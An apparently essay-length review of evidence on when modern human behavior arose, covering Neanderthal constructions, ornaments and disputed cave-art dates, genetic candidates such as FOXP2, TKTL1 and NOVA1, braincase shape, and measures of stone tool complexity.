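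At Bruniquel, about 400 pieces of broken stalagmite form six structures, including rings, on the floor of a chamber 336 meters from the cave entrance, in total darkness. Jaubert, Verheyden and Genty, in *Early Neanderthal constructions deep in Bruniquel Cave in southwestern France*, describe the structures as regular in shape, and there are traces of fire on them. *The conquest of the dark spaces* explains how they were dated. The tips of the stalagmites stopped growing when people broke them off, which gives a maximum age, and the calcite that later grew over the structures gives a minimum. Together these date the construction to 176.5 ± 2.1 ka.

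Nobody knows what the stalagmite rings in Bruniquel Cave were for. The archaeologist Wil Roebroeks pointed out in the Associated Press' *Scientists* (2016) that no similar rings exist anywhere else, which makes any theory about them hard to test. He suggested that Neanderthal teenagers exploring the cave could have made them. Even teenagers would have needed to keep a light burning far underground while they broke and moved hundreds of stalagmites, so the rings are strong evidence of planning, though weak evidence of symbolism.

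### Shells, claws and ochre

At Cueva de los Aviones, in southeastern Spain, excavators found seashells with holes and traces of pigment. Researchers first dated them to about 50,000 years ago, when contact with *Homo sapiens* was conceivable. Uranium-series dating of a mineral layer above the deposit later raised the age to between 115,000 and 120,000 years, which makes contact very unlikely. *An Ochered Fossil Marine Shell From the Mousterian of Fumane Cave, Italy* notes that the holes are natural. Neanderthals may have chosen shells that they could string, but the holes alone do not show that they wore them.

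Eagle claws are another possible ornament. *From Neandertals to modern humans* lists eight Neanderthal-period sites in France, Italy and Croatia where cut marks on the toe bones show that people removed the claws. Some caution is necessary because *Provenance, modification and use of manganese-rich rocks at Le Moustier (Dordogne, France)* reports that several supposed engravings and ornaments turned out to be natural.

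Ochre is more common. At Terra Amata in southern France, people left 77 pieces about 380,000 years ago, some of them ground or scraped. *Evidence for symbolic use of ochre by Micoquian Neanderthals in Crimea* (d'Errico, Mauran and colleagues, 2025) examines 16 pieces from Crimea and mainland Ukraine. One is a yellow crayon that someone resharpened repeatedly, another is probably a broken crayon, and a third has engraved and polished surfaces. Someone who keeps sharpening a crayon probably wants to draw fine lines, which hide-tanning does not require. The other 13 pieces could have had purely practical uses.

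D'Errico and colleagues find that Neanderthals worked ochre in much the same ways as people in Africa at the time. Both groups also ate shellfish. *Earliest Known Use of Marine Resources by Neanderthals* dates the practice at Bajondillo Cave in southern Spain to about 150,000 years ago, close in age to the shellfish remains at Pinnacle Point in South Africa. The two populations lived so far apart that they are unlikely to have learned it from each other.

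### The Spanish cave art dispute

The boldest claim about Neanderthal symbolism is that it included cave art in Spain. Hoffmann, Standish and colleagues made this claim in *U-Th dating of carbonate crusts reveals Neanderthal origin of Iberian cave art* (2018), after using uranium-series dating on mineral crusts covering red paint in three caves. The minimum ages were 64.8 ka for a ladder-shaped sign at La Pasiega, 66.7 ka for a hand stencil at Maltravieso and 65.5 ka for painted stalagmite curtains at Ardales. The team attributed the art to Neanderthals because no other humans are known from Spain at that time.

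At La Pasiega the team took three samples from one crust, working inward toward the paint.

| Sample | Age (ka) | Uranium (billionths of a gram per gram) |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | 51.6 ± 1.1 | 289 |
| Middle | 54.4 ± 1.4 | 216 |
| Inner | 79.7 ± 14.9 | 178 |

The published minimum is the age of the inner sample less its error:

79.7 − 14.9 = 64.8 ka

The error is large because the inner sample contained more thorium from dirt, which the team had to subtract. Even the outer sample would make the sign more than 50,000 years old.

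The main objection is that the crusts lost uranium through leaching, which made them look too old. Hoffmann and colleagues, like the Sulawesi team, tried to rule this out by checking that the ages increase in order toward the paint, and they do. White, Bosinski and colleagues (2020) reply in *Still no archaeological evidence that Neanderthals created Iberian cave art* that steady leaching would also leave the ages in order, because the outer layers have had less time to lose uranium. If they are right, the check is less reassuring for the Sulawesi stencil too.

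Pons-Branchu, Sanchidrián and colleagues (2020), in *U-series dating at Nerja cave reveal open system*, found that samples with less uranium tend to give older ages in all three caves, as would happen if uranium had leaked out and made the samples look older than they are. The La Pasiega crust fits this pattern, but three samples are too few to establish it, and the inner layer may instead have formed with less uranium.

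White and colleagues also make several archaeological arguments, some stronger than others. They list 28 other dated crusts from La Pasiega, none older than about 23,000 years, including one of about 3,000 years on the other side of the same sign. But a crust can form at any time after the painting, so a young crust does not contradict an old one. They also note that none of the more than 130 radiocarbon dates for cave paintings is older than 38,000 years, but radiocarbon dating works on charcoal, and the disputed markings are in red ochre, which contains no carbon. Their best argument is the similarity in style to signs at two nearby caves, which have the same three-part design and radiocarbon dates of roughly 19,000 to 17,000 years.

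Other critics, led by Maxime Aubert, questioned whether people had painted the red patches at Ardales and whether the crusts at the other two caves lay over the paint. *Response to Aubert et al.'s reply* (2019) rejects both criticisms. The hand stencil at Maltravieso, at least, can hardly be an accident, so the question there is whether the dated crust lies on top of the paint and has kept its uranium.

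Standish, Pettitt and colleagues (2025), in *The age of hand stencils in Maltravieso cave (Extremadura, Spain)*, sampled 22 more crusts from the cave and again found some minimum ages in the Neanderthal period. This makes a single bad sample a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out leaching, because many of the same researchers used the same method. *Investigating ancient human DNA preservation on cave walls and in rock art* describes a search for DNA in pigment from 24 rock art panels, including the Maltravieso stencils. DNA from a painter could identify the species without a date for the crust.

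It is plausible but unproven that Neanderthals made the Spanish art. Other evidence that they marked cave walls comes from La Roche-Cotard, a French cave that sediment sealed about 57,000 years ago. *The earliest unambiguous Neanderthal engravings on cave walls* attributes the finger marks there to Neanderthals.

### Finds from the time of contact

*Direct evidence of Neanderthal fibre technology and its cognitive and behavioral implications* (Hardy, Moncel and colleagues, 2020) describes a 6.2-millimeter piece of cord from Abri du Maras, found stuck to the underside of a stone flake three meters below the surface. Its maker had twisted three bundles of bark fiber in one direction, then wound them together in the other so that they would not unravel. To rule out modern contamination, the team compared the fibers with 18 materials present during the excavation, and none matched. The next-oldest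 surviving fibers the paper cites are about 19,000 years old.

Hardy and colleagues infer that the maker understood numbers and was the cognitive equal of people today. That goes too far, because a person can learn to twist cord by practice without thinking about numbers. The fragment is also the only clear piece of cord from the site. The technique could have come from *Homo sapiens*, who may have lived at Grotte Mandrin in the Rhône valley 54,000 years ago. Abri du Maras is in the same valley, near a tributary of the Rhône.

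Contact with modern humans is a more serious problem for the Châtelperronian, a stone tool industry usually attributed to the last Neanderthals of western Europe. Its makers wore pierced animal teeth and used large amounts of red and black pigment. At the Grotte du Renne in central France, they left ochre on bone awls and hide-softening tools, which may mean they tanned or colored their clothes. Some archaeologists suspect that the ornaments there slipped down from Aurignacian layers above.

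Even if the ornaments were found in their original layer, Neanderthals may have copied them from *Homo sapiens*, who were already wearing bear-tooth pendants at Bacho Kiro. Skeptics have called it an "impossible coincidence" that Neanderthals would invent ornaments independently just as the newcomers arrived. Hoffmann and colleagues say their Spanish dates settle this debate by showing a much older Neanderthal tradition. But those dates are disputed, and painting a cave wall is different from wearing pierced teeth. The eagle claws are a better precedent, if Neanderthals wore them.

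### Shared practices in the Levant

The two groups had met much earlier in the Levant. In *Evidence from Tinshemet Cave in Israel suggests behavioural uniformity across Homo groups*, Zaidner, Prévost and colleagues (2025) describe skeletons about 100,000 years old, with their bones still in place, alongside ochre, animal remains and stone tools. They compared the cave with other sites in the region from 130 to 80 ka, some with *Homo sapiens* and some with Neanderthal-like people. Toolmaking, reliance on large game, burials and the use of ochre with the dead were similar across the sites.

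Similar hunting might only mean that the groups lived among the same animals. Burial with ochre is harder to explain that way, and Zaidner and colleagues attribute the shared customs to contact and interbreeding. The finds do not show which group started these customs.

Üçağızlı II, a cave on the Turkish coast just north of Syria, has Neanderthal and *Homo sapiens* occupations in a single sequence. *Long-term cultural continuity across the Neanderthal–modern human sequence at Üçağızlı II Cave* (Baykara, Turan and colleagues, 2026) dates the first to 77–59 ka and the second to 59–47 ka. Both groups made the same style of flint tools and hunted the same animals, mainly wild goats, deer and boar. Both also brought in shells of *Columbella rustica*, a small sea snail not worth eating. Live Science's *Neanderthals and modern humans may have shared culture 59,000 years ago* reports that one shell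 from the Neanderthal period had changed color, apparently from deliberate heating.

The evidence for shared ornaments is thin. JST's *Evidence suggests cultural exchange between Neanderthals and humans* (2026) counts 29 of these shells, only six with holes, and fossils from five people. The deposit is 30 centimeters thick and covers 30,000 years, so a shell that an animal or a person's foot pushed down a few centimeters could end up among the remains of the other species. Such mixing matters less for the tools, because there are more than 19,000 of them. Baykara told Hunt, in *Prehistoric cave discoveries hint at shared culture between Neanderthals and humans*, that the team cannot yet prove direct contact.

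*Homo sapiens* lived at Üçağızlı II until 47,000 years ago and made tools like those of their Neanderthal predecessors. This is evidence against the idea that *Homo sapiens* brought a superior culture wherever they went. *The first Neanderthal remains from an open-air Middle Palaeolithic site* reports that the two groups' material remains elsewhere in the Levant are so alike that researchers could not assign any open-air site to either group until they found Neanderthal bones at one in northern Israel.

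### Denisovans

Researchers can securely attribute very little behavior to Denisovans. The best candidate from China is an engraved bone from Lingjing, about 125,000 years old, with microscopic traces of ochre in the lines, but D'Errico and colleagues say only that Denisovans "possibly" lived there.

Denisova Cave in Siberia has pierced-tooth pendants and bone points from about 49,000 to 43,000 years ago. Some of its excavators attribute them to Denisovans, but DNA shows that Denisovans, Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* all used the cave, and *Homo sapiens* had reached western Siberia by about 45,000 years ago. A pendant in the same layer as a Denisovan bone could have belonged to anyone who visited over several thousand years. DNA from one deer-tooth pendant in the cave shows that its wearer was a *Homo sapiens* woman who lived about 20,000 years ago, but researchers have not identified the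 owners of the older pendants. Evidence from Denisovans therefore cannot yet help to decide whether the common ancestor could make ornaments.

### A difference in capacity or in circumstances

There is still a case that Neanderthals were different. White and colleagues call Neanderthal symbolic practices "exceedingly rare and often ambiguous", and no Neanderthal site has figurines or pictures of animals. Africa has more than 25,000 pieces of ochre from 87 sites dated to between 500 and 40 ka, according to a survey that d'Errico and colleagues cite, though many lack proof of human use. Hawks disagrees with White and colleagues, arguing that visual culture was an important part of life in many Neanderthal societies.

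Some researchers attribute the difference to cognition. The archaeologist April Nowell told Live Science that some studies suggest Neanderthals had less flexible thinking and more limited language, though others dispute this. Garofoli (2015), in *Neanderthal cognitive equivalence*, argues that ornaments cannot settle the question, because people could learn what beads signify by association. This is a fair objection to treating Neanderthal beads as proof of cognitive equality, but it applies just as much to early African beads.

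Circumstances could also explain much of the difference. DNA from Chagyrskaya Cave in Siberia suggests a community of perhaps 10 to 20 Neanderthals, some closely related. Neanderthals also had heavier bodies than most *Homo sapiens* and, by some estimates, needed a few hundred more calories a day. If so, the same territory would have supported fewer of them. If contact between groups helps people keep inventions, as Sterelny and Hiscock argue, small and isolated groups would leave a sparser record even if their members were just as able.

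But Chagyrskaya may not be typical. Late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe were genetically diverse and connected with one another, according to a research summary by CARTA (2026), an institute in California. *Archaeological evidence for two culture diverse Neanderthal populations in the North Caucasus* also reports contact between groups with different toolmaking traditions. Some *Homo sapiens* populations were small as well, including the tiny group at Ranis, which also died out.

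The comparison is fairest for the period before 50,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* in Africa had no known figurines either. *Reply to Slimak et al*, from the Spanish cave art team, points out that at least 50,000 years separate the first symbolic objects in Africa from the first figurative paintings there. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, soon after ivory carving began in Germany, so nobody can know what they would have made in another 20,000 years. The finds do not rule out a modest difference in ability, but they give no strong reason to prefer that explanation to differences in population and contact.

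Neanderthals could make fire, plan work underground and prepare pigments, but they never farmed or built towns. About 360,000 years separate the Barnham finds from their extinction, more than 30 times as long as farming has existed. If they inherited these abilities from the ancestor they shared with us, hominins with these abilities lived for more than 500,000 years before anyone farmed. Long periods without a takeoff would then be normal, and the last 11,000 years would be the exception that needs explaining. The comparison does not rule out a further ability that *Homo sapiens* acquired late and Neanderthals lacked, but it would have to be something other than the skills shown by these finds.

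## Skulls and genomes: was there a late change in the brain?

Richard Klein explains the delay by proposing that people did not have fully modern brains until about 50,000 years ago. Artifacts alone cannot settle whether he is right, because people with modern brains may have left no beads or figurines. Skulls and DNA provide separate evidence, although neither preserves the wiring of an ancient brain.

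### Klein's hypothesis and its predictions

Klein (1995), in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, noted that for more than two million years, until about 50 ka, bodies and behavior changed slowly and roughly together. The oldest known stone tools date from about when average brain size first rose, and hand axes appeared with the larger-brained *Homo ergaster*. After 50 ka, skeletons changed little while tools and customs changed much faster. Klein argued that a final change in the brain would explain this break. By making people better at innovating, it would have let them adapt to new places through inventions, with less need to evolve new bodies.

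Brains had reached about their present size before 150 ka, so the change had to be in their internal organization. Klein suggested that it made rapid, fully grammatical speech possible. In the 2000 paper that MIT OpenCourseWare excerpts, he attributed the change to a "selectively advantageous genetic mutation". Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* puts the mutation at around 45,000 years ago and reports that the idea had few followers.

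If behavior did change suddenly, the mutation hypothesis has an advantage over explanations based on a new technology or a new kind of society. Anyone who proposes one of those has to explain why the technology or society arose when it did, and Klein thought such accounts were circular. A mutation happens by chance and needs no trigger. But this also means the hypothesis gives no reason to expect the change at 50 ka rather than at 150 ka.

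It does make several predictions:

1. Skulls from before and after 50 ka should have held brains of about the same size.
2. Convincing art, ornaments and shaped bone tools should be absent or extremely rare before 50 ka.
3. Neanderthals, whose ancestors had split from ours long before, should have lacked the new abilities.
4. At least one gene that affects the brain should have a version that spread rapidly at about that time.
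5. All living populations should carry that version, including any that had already separated from the rest.

The prediction about brain size is correct, but it also follows from the other accounts of the delay. The shell beads from Morocco, the engraved ochre from Blombos and the Neanderthals' use of pigment all count against the predictions about behavior. Already in 1995, Klein called the Katanda bone points perhaps the most serious obstacle to his account, and the Châtelperronian "a major puzzle". Nobody could test the genetic predictions then, because no one had yet sequenced a human genome.

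Klein also assumed that natural selection for better brains drove most earlier advances, which made one more such step seem likely. That assumption has lost some support. The University of Tübingen's *Larger Brain, Smaller Face* (2026) describes a test of it by Mark Hubbe and Katerina Harvati, who compared measurements of 87 fossil skulls with six models of evolution. Random change and long periods of little change fitted brain growth better than steady selection did. They allow for short bursts of faster change, so their result does not exclude one at 50 ka.

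### FOXP2

For several years, a gene called FOXP2 looked like the mutation Klein had predicted. It codes for a protein that controls the activity of other genes. People with one damaged copy of the gene have difficulty with speech and language, even if their intelligence is otherwise normal. The human protein differs from the chimpanzee version in two of its building blocks, called amino acids.

In 2002 Wolfgang Enard and colleagues looked for signs that natural selection had spread the human version of the gene. When selection strongly favors a mutation, the DNA on either side spreads with it, because chromosomes have too little time to break up the stretch by exchanging pieces. Most people then have almost the same sequence around the mutation, a pattern called a selective sweep. Enard's team examined three short stretches of the gene in 20 people and inferred a sweep within the past 200,000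 years. Stanford Magazine's *RED ALL OVER* gave the mutation's age as around 100,000 years. Klein welcomed the result as evidence that genes could have changed human thinking after the brain reached its modern size, and expected researchers to date more such genes soon.

Five years later, Johannes Krause and colleagues found the same two changes in Neanderthals. A mutation that both lineages inherited must be more than half a million years old. Krause's team proposed that the sweep had begun before the lineages separated, but other geneticists replied that the variation around the gene suggested a much more recent sweep.

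Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018), in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, found that the pattern probably came from the choice of people in the 2002 sample. They used the same statistic as Enard's team, Tajima's D, which compares two measures of genetic variation:

D = (average difference between pairs of people − difference expected from the number of variable sites) ÷ expected scatter

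A sweep removes old variation, and the mutations that arise afterward are still rare. The sample then has many variable sites but few differences between any two people, which makes Tajima's D strongly negative. Population growth has the same effect, so a negative value is weak evidence of a sweep until researchers compare it with the rest of the genome. Atkinson and colleagues made this comparison for 53 people from around the world.

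| Sample | D for FOXP2 | Average for stretches of the same length | In the lowest 5 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −1.305 | −0.760 | Yes |
| Africans | −0.573 | −0.425 | No |
| Non-Africans | −0.657 | −0.164 | No |

The apparent sweep shows up only when Africans and non-Africans are pooled in one sample, as they were in 2002. A second, larger set of genomes gave the same result for the whole gene. In the three stretches that Enard's team studied, it gave an unusually low value for non-Africans, but a sweep confined to non-Africans could not explain an ability that Africans also have.

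Language cannot depend on a change in another part of FOXP2 that had seemed more promising. In 2013 Tomislav Maricic and colleagues reported this change in a non-coding stretch of the gene. Neanderthals lacked it and nearly all living people seemed to have it, and it may affect how active the gene is. Atkinson and colleagues checked more African populations and found the older version at a frequency of 43 percent among the ǂKhomani San of South Africa, 17 percent among San in Namibia and 7 percent among the Luhya of Kenya. All of these people speak fluently, whichever version they carry.

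FOXP2 still matters for speech, as the effects of damaged copies show. Selection may have favored it in a distant ancestor, though the test for selection before 200 ka was inconclusive. But the gene provides no evidence of a change at 50 ka.

### TKTL1 and NOVA1

Researchers have since looked for other proteins that differ between living people and Neanderthals, and tested what the differences do. In 2022 Anneline Pinson, Wieland Huttner and colleagues studied TKTL1, whose modern version differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid. They put each version into the developing brains of mouse embryos. The modern version increased the number of basal radial glia, cells that produce many neurons, but the Neanderthal version did not. The team also grew small clumps of human brain tissue from stem cells and edited some to carry the Neanderthal version. The edited tissue made fewer basal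 radial glia and fewer neurons.

The experiments show an effect on growing cells, but the modern version can explain modern behavior only if people need it. The Pinson team's data suggested that 99.97 percent of people carry it. *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, published by Mattias Jakobsson and colleagues in December 2025, reports very different figures from southern Africa. The Neanderthal-like version makes up 32 percent of the copies in a sample of living Khoe-San, the region's indigenous hunter-gatherers and herders, and 27 percent in seven ancient people from South Africa. Jakobsson's team calls the modern version a "false positive" and thinks it is unlikely to have been important for complex human thought.

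Geneticists have often wrongly concluded that all living people share a genetic change, because genetic databases include few southern Africans. In one case, they listed 113 protein changes that all living people supposedly shared and a Neanderthal lacked. When they checked 25 Khoe-San genomes, they found that 24 of the 113 vary among living people.

NOVA1 is a stronger candidate. It helps neurons edit the genetic messages from which they make proteins, and again the human version differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid. In 2025 Yoko Tajima, Robert Darnell and colleagues gave mice the human version. The pups called differently when separated from their mothers, and the adult males made different courtship calls. In a database of about 650,000 people, all but six carried the human version.

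Mouse squeaks are very different from grammar, though, and the six people were anonymous, so nobody could find out whether they spoke normally. The experiment also doesn't show when the mutation arose. Nearly everyone today carries it and Neanderthals lacked it, so it could have spread at any time in the past half-million years. If southern Africans already had it before they mixed with newcomers, it is probably several times older than Klein's date.

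### Populations that separated before 50 ka

Renfrew reasoned that people must have had the capacity for language before they left Africa, because all their descendants share it. The same reasoning implies a much earlier date when applied to populations that separated within Africa.

Jakobsson and colleagues sequenced DNA from 28 people who lived in South Africa between 10,200 and 150 years ago. They estimate that the ancestors of the ancient southern Africans separated from those of everyone else about 310,000 to 240,000 years ago. The estimate depends on assumptions about mutation rates and the length of a generation, but even large errors in these would still place the separation far earlier than 50,000 years ago.

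The team looked for later contact by comparing a person from Matjes River, on the south coast, with one ancient person from eastern Africa and one from western Africa. Eastern and western Africans separated roughly 200,000 to 150,000 years ago, so if either group had later contributed much ancestry to the south, the person from Matjes River should have been more closely related to that group. Instead, that person was equally related to both. The first clear signs of newcomers' DNA date from only about 1,400 years ago.

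Living Khoe-San would have been a less clean test, because even the least mixed get about 21 percent of their ancestry from other groups and might have inherited a crucial gene from them. The older genomes make that very unlikely. People in southern Africa were making Later Stone Age ornaments and painting on rock thousands of years before those groups arrived.

If the mutation dates to 50 ka, it must therefore have entered southern Africa through interbreeding too slight to detect. That is possible, because a useful gene can enter a population through a few matings and then spread by selection. For example, the gene variant that helps Tibetans live at high altitude came from Denisovans, though Tibetans have very little other Denisovan DNA.

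But the gene would also have needed time to spread. A standard approximation for a favorable mutation in a single, well-mixed population is

generations to spread = 2 × ln(2N) ÷ s

where N is the effective population size and s is the advantage that each copy gives. With N at 10,000 and 29 years to a generation, an advantage of 10 percent gives about 5,700 years. An advantage of 1 percent gives about 57,000 years, so a mutation from 50 ka would still be spreading today. Ten percent is an enormous advantage by the standards of known human genes, and Africa's population was scattered rather than well mixed. A mutation at 50 ka would also have had to reach the people who were then settling Eurasia, as well as those at the southern tip of Africa.

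The mutation could instead have arisen in southern Africa and spread north. Jakobsson and colleagues find signs that people moved out of the region more than 8,000 years ago and think this may have happened as early as 70,000 years ago. A southern origin removes the need to explain how the mutation reached the south, but it would still have had to spread through every other population in Africa.

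The simplest explanation is that the ancestors of all living people had the necessary abilities before the southern African branch separated. Similar selection could also have raised those abilities independently in several populations, but that differs from Klein's hypothesis of a single mutation.

### Why braincases became rounder

The best fossil evidence for a late change in the brain is the rounding of the braincase. A growing brain leaves its outline on the inside of the skull, so researchers scan a fossil with X-rays and make a digital cast of the cavity, called an endocast. Endocasts are too smooth to have many natural landmarks, so researchers place hundreds of points on each one in geometrically matching positions. They then shift, turn and rescale the points until the casts line up as closely as possible, which leaves only differences in shape.

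Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz used this method in *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018) to compare their 20 fossils with 89 skulls of present-day people, and dated the modern shape to between about 100 and 35 ka. The parietal region, toward the top and back of the head, and the cerebellum, below it at the back, bulged outward over time. The Max Planck Society links these areas to planning, memory, language and tool use, among many other functions.

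The team found a gradual change, which weakens any support its timing might give Klein. Popular Archaeology's *Modern Human Brain Shape Evolved Gradually, Ushering in Modern Behavior* reports that they argued for a slow change in how the brain develops and did not attribute modern behavior to a specific genetic change. In living people, the round shape forms within a few months around birth, when much of the brain's wiring is also forming. In *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, Neubauer concedes that a change in shape need not have altered how the brain worked.

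Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, proposed that the face altered the shape of the braincase. The brain is nearly full-sized by the age of five or six, but the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood. If early people had differently shaped brains, their children's endocasts should already differ from those of children today, whereas if the face was the cause, the difference should appear only as the children grew up.

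The team tested this on three fossil children and three adults from Herto, Skhul and Qafzeh, dated to between about 160 and 100 ka. One of the children, from Herto, died at six or seven. The children's endocasts did not differ significantly from those of living children (p = 0.36, meaning that chance alone would often produce a difference as large), but the adults' did differ from those of living adults (p = 0.002). Early people also had much larger faces, and the ratio of braincase size to face size accounted for 46 percent of the variation in endocast shape across the whole sample, which included other hominins.

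Zollikofer and colleagues conclude that the human brain has not changed substantially in the past 200,000 years. Faces may have shrunk because people ate softer food or needed less oxygen. Skulls also became rounder and faces smaller as farming spread and people took up softer diets, but few people would infer that early farmers had a new kind of brain.

Three children are too few to support such a firm conclusion. Their endocasts lay at the edge of the modern range, and a test on so small a sample could easily have missed a modest difference. The adults from Herto and Qafzeh also remained outside the modern range after the team allowed for face size (p = 0.01), so face size does not explain the whole difference. The team could not include Jebel Irhoud, the oldest site in the 2018 study, because its data were unavailable.

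Neubauer had rejected the idea that small faces made braincases round, because modern faces and large brains appeared long before the rounding began. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the explanation from Zollikofer and colleagues depends mainly on the size of the face. They agree that its shape has changed only moderately since 160 ka, but they find that it became much smaller.

A newer study, co-authored by Gunz, looked for the genes involved. Molz, Eising and colleagues (2024), in *Imaging genomics reveals genetic architecture of the globular human braincase*, measured braincase shape in brain scans from 33,951 people. They scored each person's braincase by its position on a line from the average Neanderthal shape to the average present-day one, then searched the genome for variants associated with the score. They found 28 places in the genome linked to roundness. Earlier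 studies had linked only four of these to the face, mostly to the shape of the nose.

This is some evidence that the face was not the main cause. It does not refute Zollikofer and colleagues, because a soft diet can change how a face grows without any change in genes. The genes that make one living person's head rounder than another's may also differ from those that changed over the past 160,000 years. All the participants had European ancestry, which is a serious limitation given the mistakes over FOXP2 and TKTL1.

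Even if the brain caused the rounding, roundness is weak evidence of intelligence. Molz and colleagues found no significant genetic overlap between a rounder braincase and overall cognitive performance. The genetic correlation with reading and language skills was weak, at 0.17, so about 3 percent of the genetic variation is shared. Some of the strongest correlations were with the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, and the team suggests that fluid pressure may help shape the skull before and after birth.

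### The case for many small changes

The genetic evidence reasonably rules out the idea that modern behavior required a single mutation that arose at 50 ka. No known gene has the right history, and the deep population split in southern Africa makes it hard to see how such a gene could have reached everyone. The evidence is much less decisive against a slow change involving many genes.

*The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* suggests that many genetic changes, each with a small effect, produced modern language. The study examined ten genes linked to language impairment and dyslexia and found signs of selection after the split from Neanderthals and Denisovans. *The role of contactin-associated protein-like 2 in neurodevelopmental disease* also describes such signs in one of the ten, CNTNAP2. These findings are only suggestive. The split was more than half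 a million years ago, so the period since then covers the entire history of *Homo sapiens*, and the FOXP2 case shows how easily the choice of sample can create a false signal.

Changes in proteins give little support to the idea that selection worked mainly on the brain. Jakobsson and colleagues examined the human-specific protein changes shared by everyone in their sample and found that kidney functions stood out. They suspect that changes in when and where genes are active may have mattered more in the latest stages of human evolution. They also suggest that many different combinations of gene variants can produce a fully modern person. If so, researchers may never find a short list of essential mutations.

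Slow change fits the population split better than a single mutation does. People 300,000 years ago may already have varied in memory or verbal skill, with thousands of gene variants each making a slight difference. If better talkers had more children everywhere, the helpful variants could have become more common in separate populations at the same time, without a new mutation having to spread between them.

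Culture could have started such a process. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* discusses whether genetic changes caused cultural innovation or resulted from it. In a well-known example of culture coming first, people kept cattle for thousands of years before the ability to digest milk as an adult became common among some of their descendants. Similarly, in a group that already depended on talking and teaching, children who were good at both would have had an advantage.

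Gradual genetic change could have made inventions somewhat more frequent over 200,000 years, but it would still leave much of the record unexplained, including the disappearance of toolkits. The people who stopped making Still Bay points or engraving eggshell flasks presumably had almost the same genes as their grandparents.

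## The pace of stone tool change and the gaps in the record

Every account of the delay assumes that technology changed very slowly for a long time and then sped up. Stone tools are the best way to test this, because hominins have made them for at least 3.3 million years and stone hardly decays. To do so, researchers need a way to compare a chipped pebble with a finely made blade. They also need to work out how much of any apparent speed-up comes from the patchy survival and excavation of old sites.

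### Counting the steps in a tool

*Measuring the complexity of lithic technology* (Perreault, Brantingham and colleagues, 2013) proposed scoring stone technologies by their "procedural units", manufacturing steps that each make a distinct contribution to the finished form without overlapping. The team scored 13 Paleolithic assemblages and found that complexity had increased over time, but called the results preliminary.

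*A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (Paige and Perreault 2023) lists 33 possible units, including heating the stone, turning the core between blows, resting it on an anvil, striking it through a punch and blunting one edge of the finished piece. The researchers read published descriptions of each technology and marked every unit as present or absent, following a codebook with examples of sufficient and insufficient evidence. A technology's score is the number of units present.

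Toolmakers at Gona in Ethiopia, about 2.6 million years ago, held a stone in one hand, struck it with a hard hammer and turned it between blows, which counts as three units. Toolmakers at Nyabusosi in Uganda, about 1.8 million years ago, used seven units. They used the same three and also shaped the core's face, shaped its sides, prepared the surface before striking it, and removed flakes that ran past the middle of the stone.

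The score measures how many techniques a toolmaker combined, not how hard they were. Each technique counts once even if the toolmaker repeated it a hundred times, and heating silcrete slowly enough to keep it from cracking counts the same as turning a core over. Other measures can give a different ranking. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, cites a study of how far toolmakers nested one task inside another, in which prepared cores scored higher than the blades that followed them.

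### Scores over 3.3 million years

In a thesis, Paige scored 56 toolmaking sequences. They range from one from Lomekwi in Kenya, where toolmakers used only a hammer and an anvil, to one that Hawaiians followed to make stone adzes about 200 years ago.

| Period | Sequences | Range of scores | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3–0.8 million years ago | 12 | 2–7 | 5 |
| 770–12 ka | 28 | 5–15 | 10 |
| Holocene | 16 | 6–19 | 11.5 |

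To interpret these scores, researchers need to know how complex a technology can get without cumulative culture. Chimpanzee nut-cracking with a hammer and anvil scores two. Chimpanzees in one part of the Republic of Congo make brush-tipped sticks for termite fishing, which Paige scores at six. Mark Moore and Yinika Perston ran an experiment in which each blow to a stone fell at a randomly chosen spot. Some of the resulting stones looked like hand axes or prepared cores, and the longest sequence had five steps.

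Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, added tools made by inexperienced people to these baselines. According to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), the baselines ranged from one to six steps. Ancient tools stayed within that range until 1.8 million years ago, then took four to seven steps until about 600,000 years ago and five to 18 afterward. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* gives a maximum of 19 steps, for a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago.

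Paige's thesis and the 2024 paper report similar scores but give different dates for when toolmakers passed the baselines. The thesis puts it at 1.8 million years ago, when the highest score reached seven. The paper puts it at about 600,000 years ago, when scores became significantly higher than the baselines. The later date is safer, because a score of seven is only one step more than a termite stick, which is weak evidence for a new way of learning.

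The termite stick is a questionable baseline. Its score of six combines everything researchers saw a group of chimpanzees do, including repairs. Young chimpanzees take about four years to learn to make a termite stick, and nobody fully understands how they learn. If they depend on improvements that earlier chimpanzees made, the baseline includes some cumulative culture. Researchers also cannot tell from the counts whether early toolmakers copied hand axes from one another or kept reinventing them.

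If the rise began around 600 ka, it started about 300,000 years before the first *Homo sapiens* fossils, roughly when our lineage split from that of the Neanderthals and Denisovans. The scores of Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* are consistent with a shared inheritance. Six sequences that Paige attributes to Neanderthals or their close relatives have a median score of 10.5, and 11 made by *Homo sapiens* before the Holocene have a median of 10. Samples this small could hide a moderate difference.

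Paige also counted the kinds of core and tool in larger samples of assemblages, using an expanded version of the "modes" that Shea used in eastern Africa. The median number of kinds was 8 for *Homo sapiens* and 6.5 for the other group. Paige describes this difference as not significant, but the reported p-value, 0.02, is below the usual threshold of 0.05. *Homo sapiens* may therefore have made a somewhat wider range of tools, though the comparison includes 104 of their assemblages and only 18 from the other group.

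### A jump or an acceleration?

The highest scores give a rough idea of the pace. They rose from two to seven between 3.3 and 1.8 million years ago, then only to nine by about 500,000 years ago, when people at Boxgrove in England were thinning hand axes and resharpening their tips. By 10,000 years ago the highest score was 19. That is one new step every 300,000 years at first, one every 650,000 years in the middle period and one every 49,000 years after Boxgrove.

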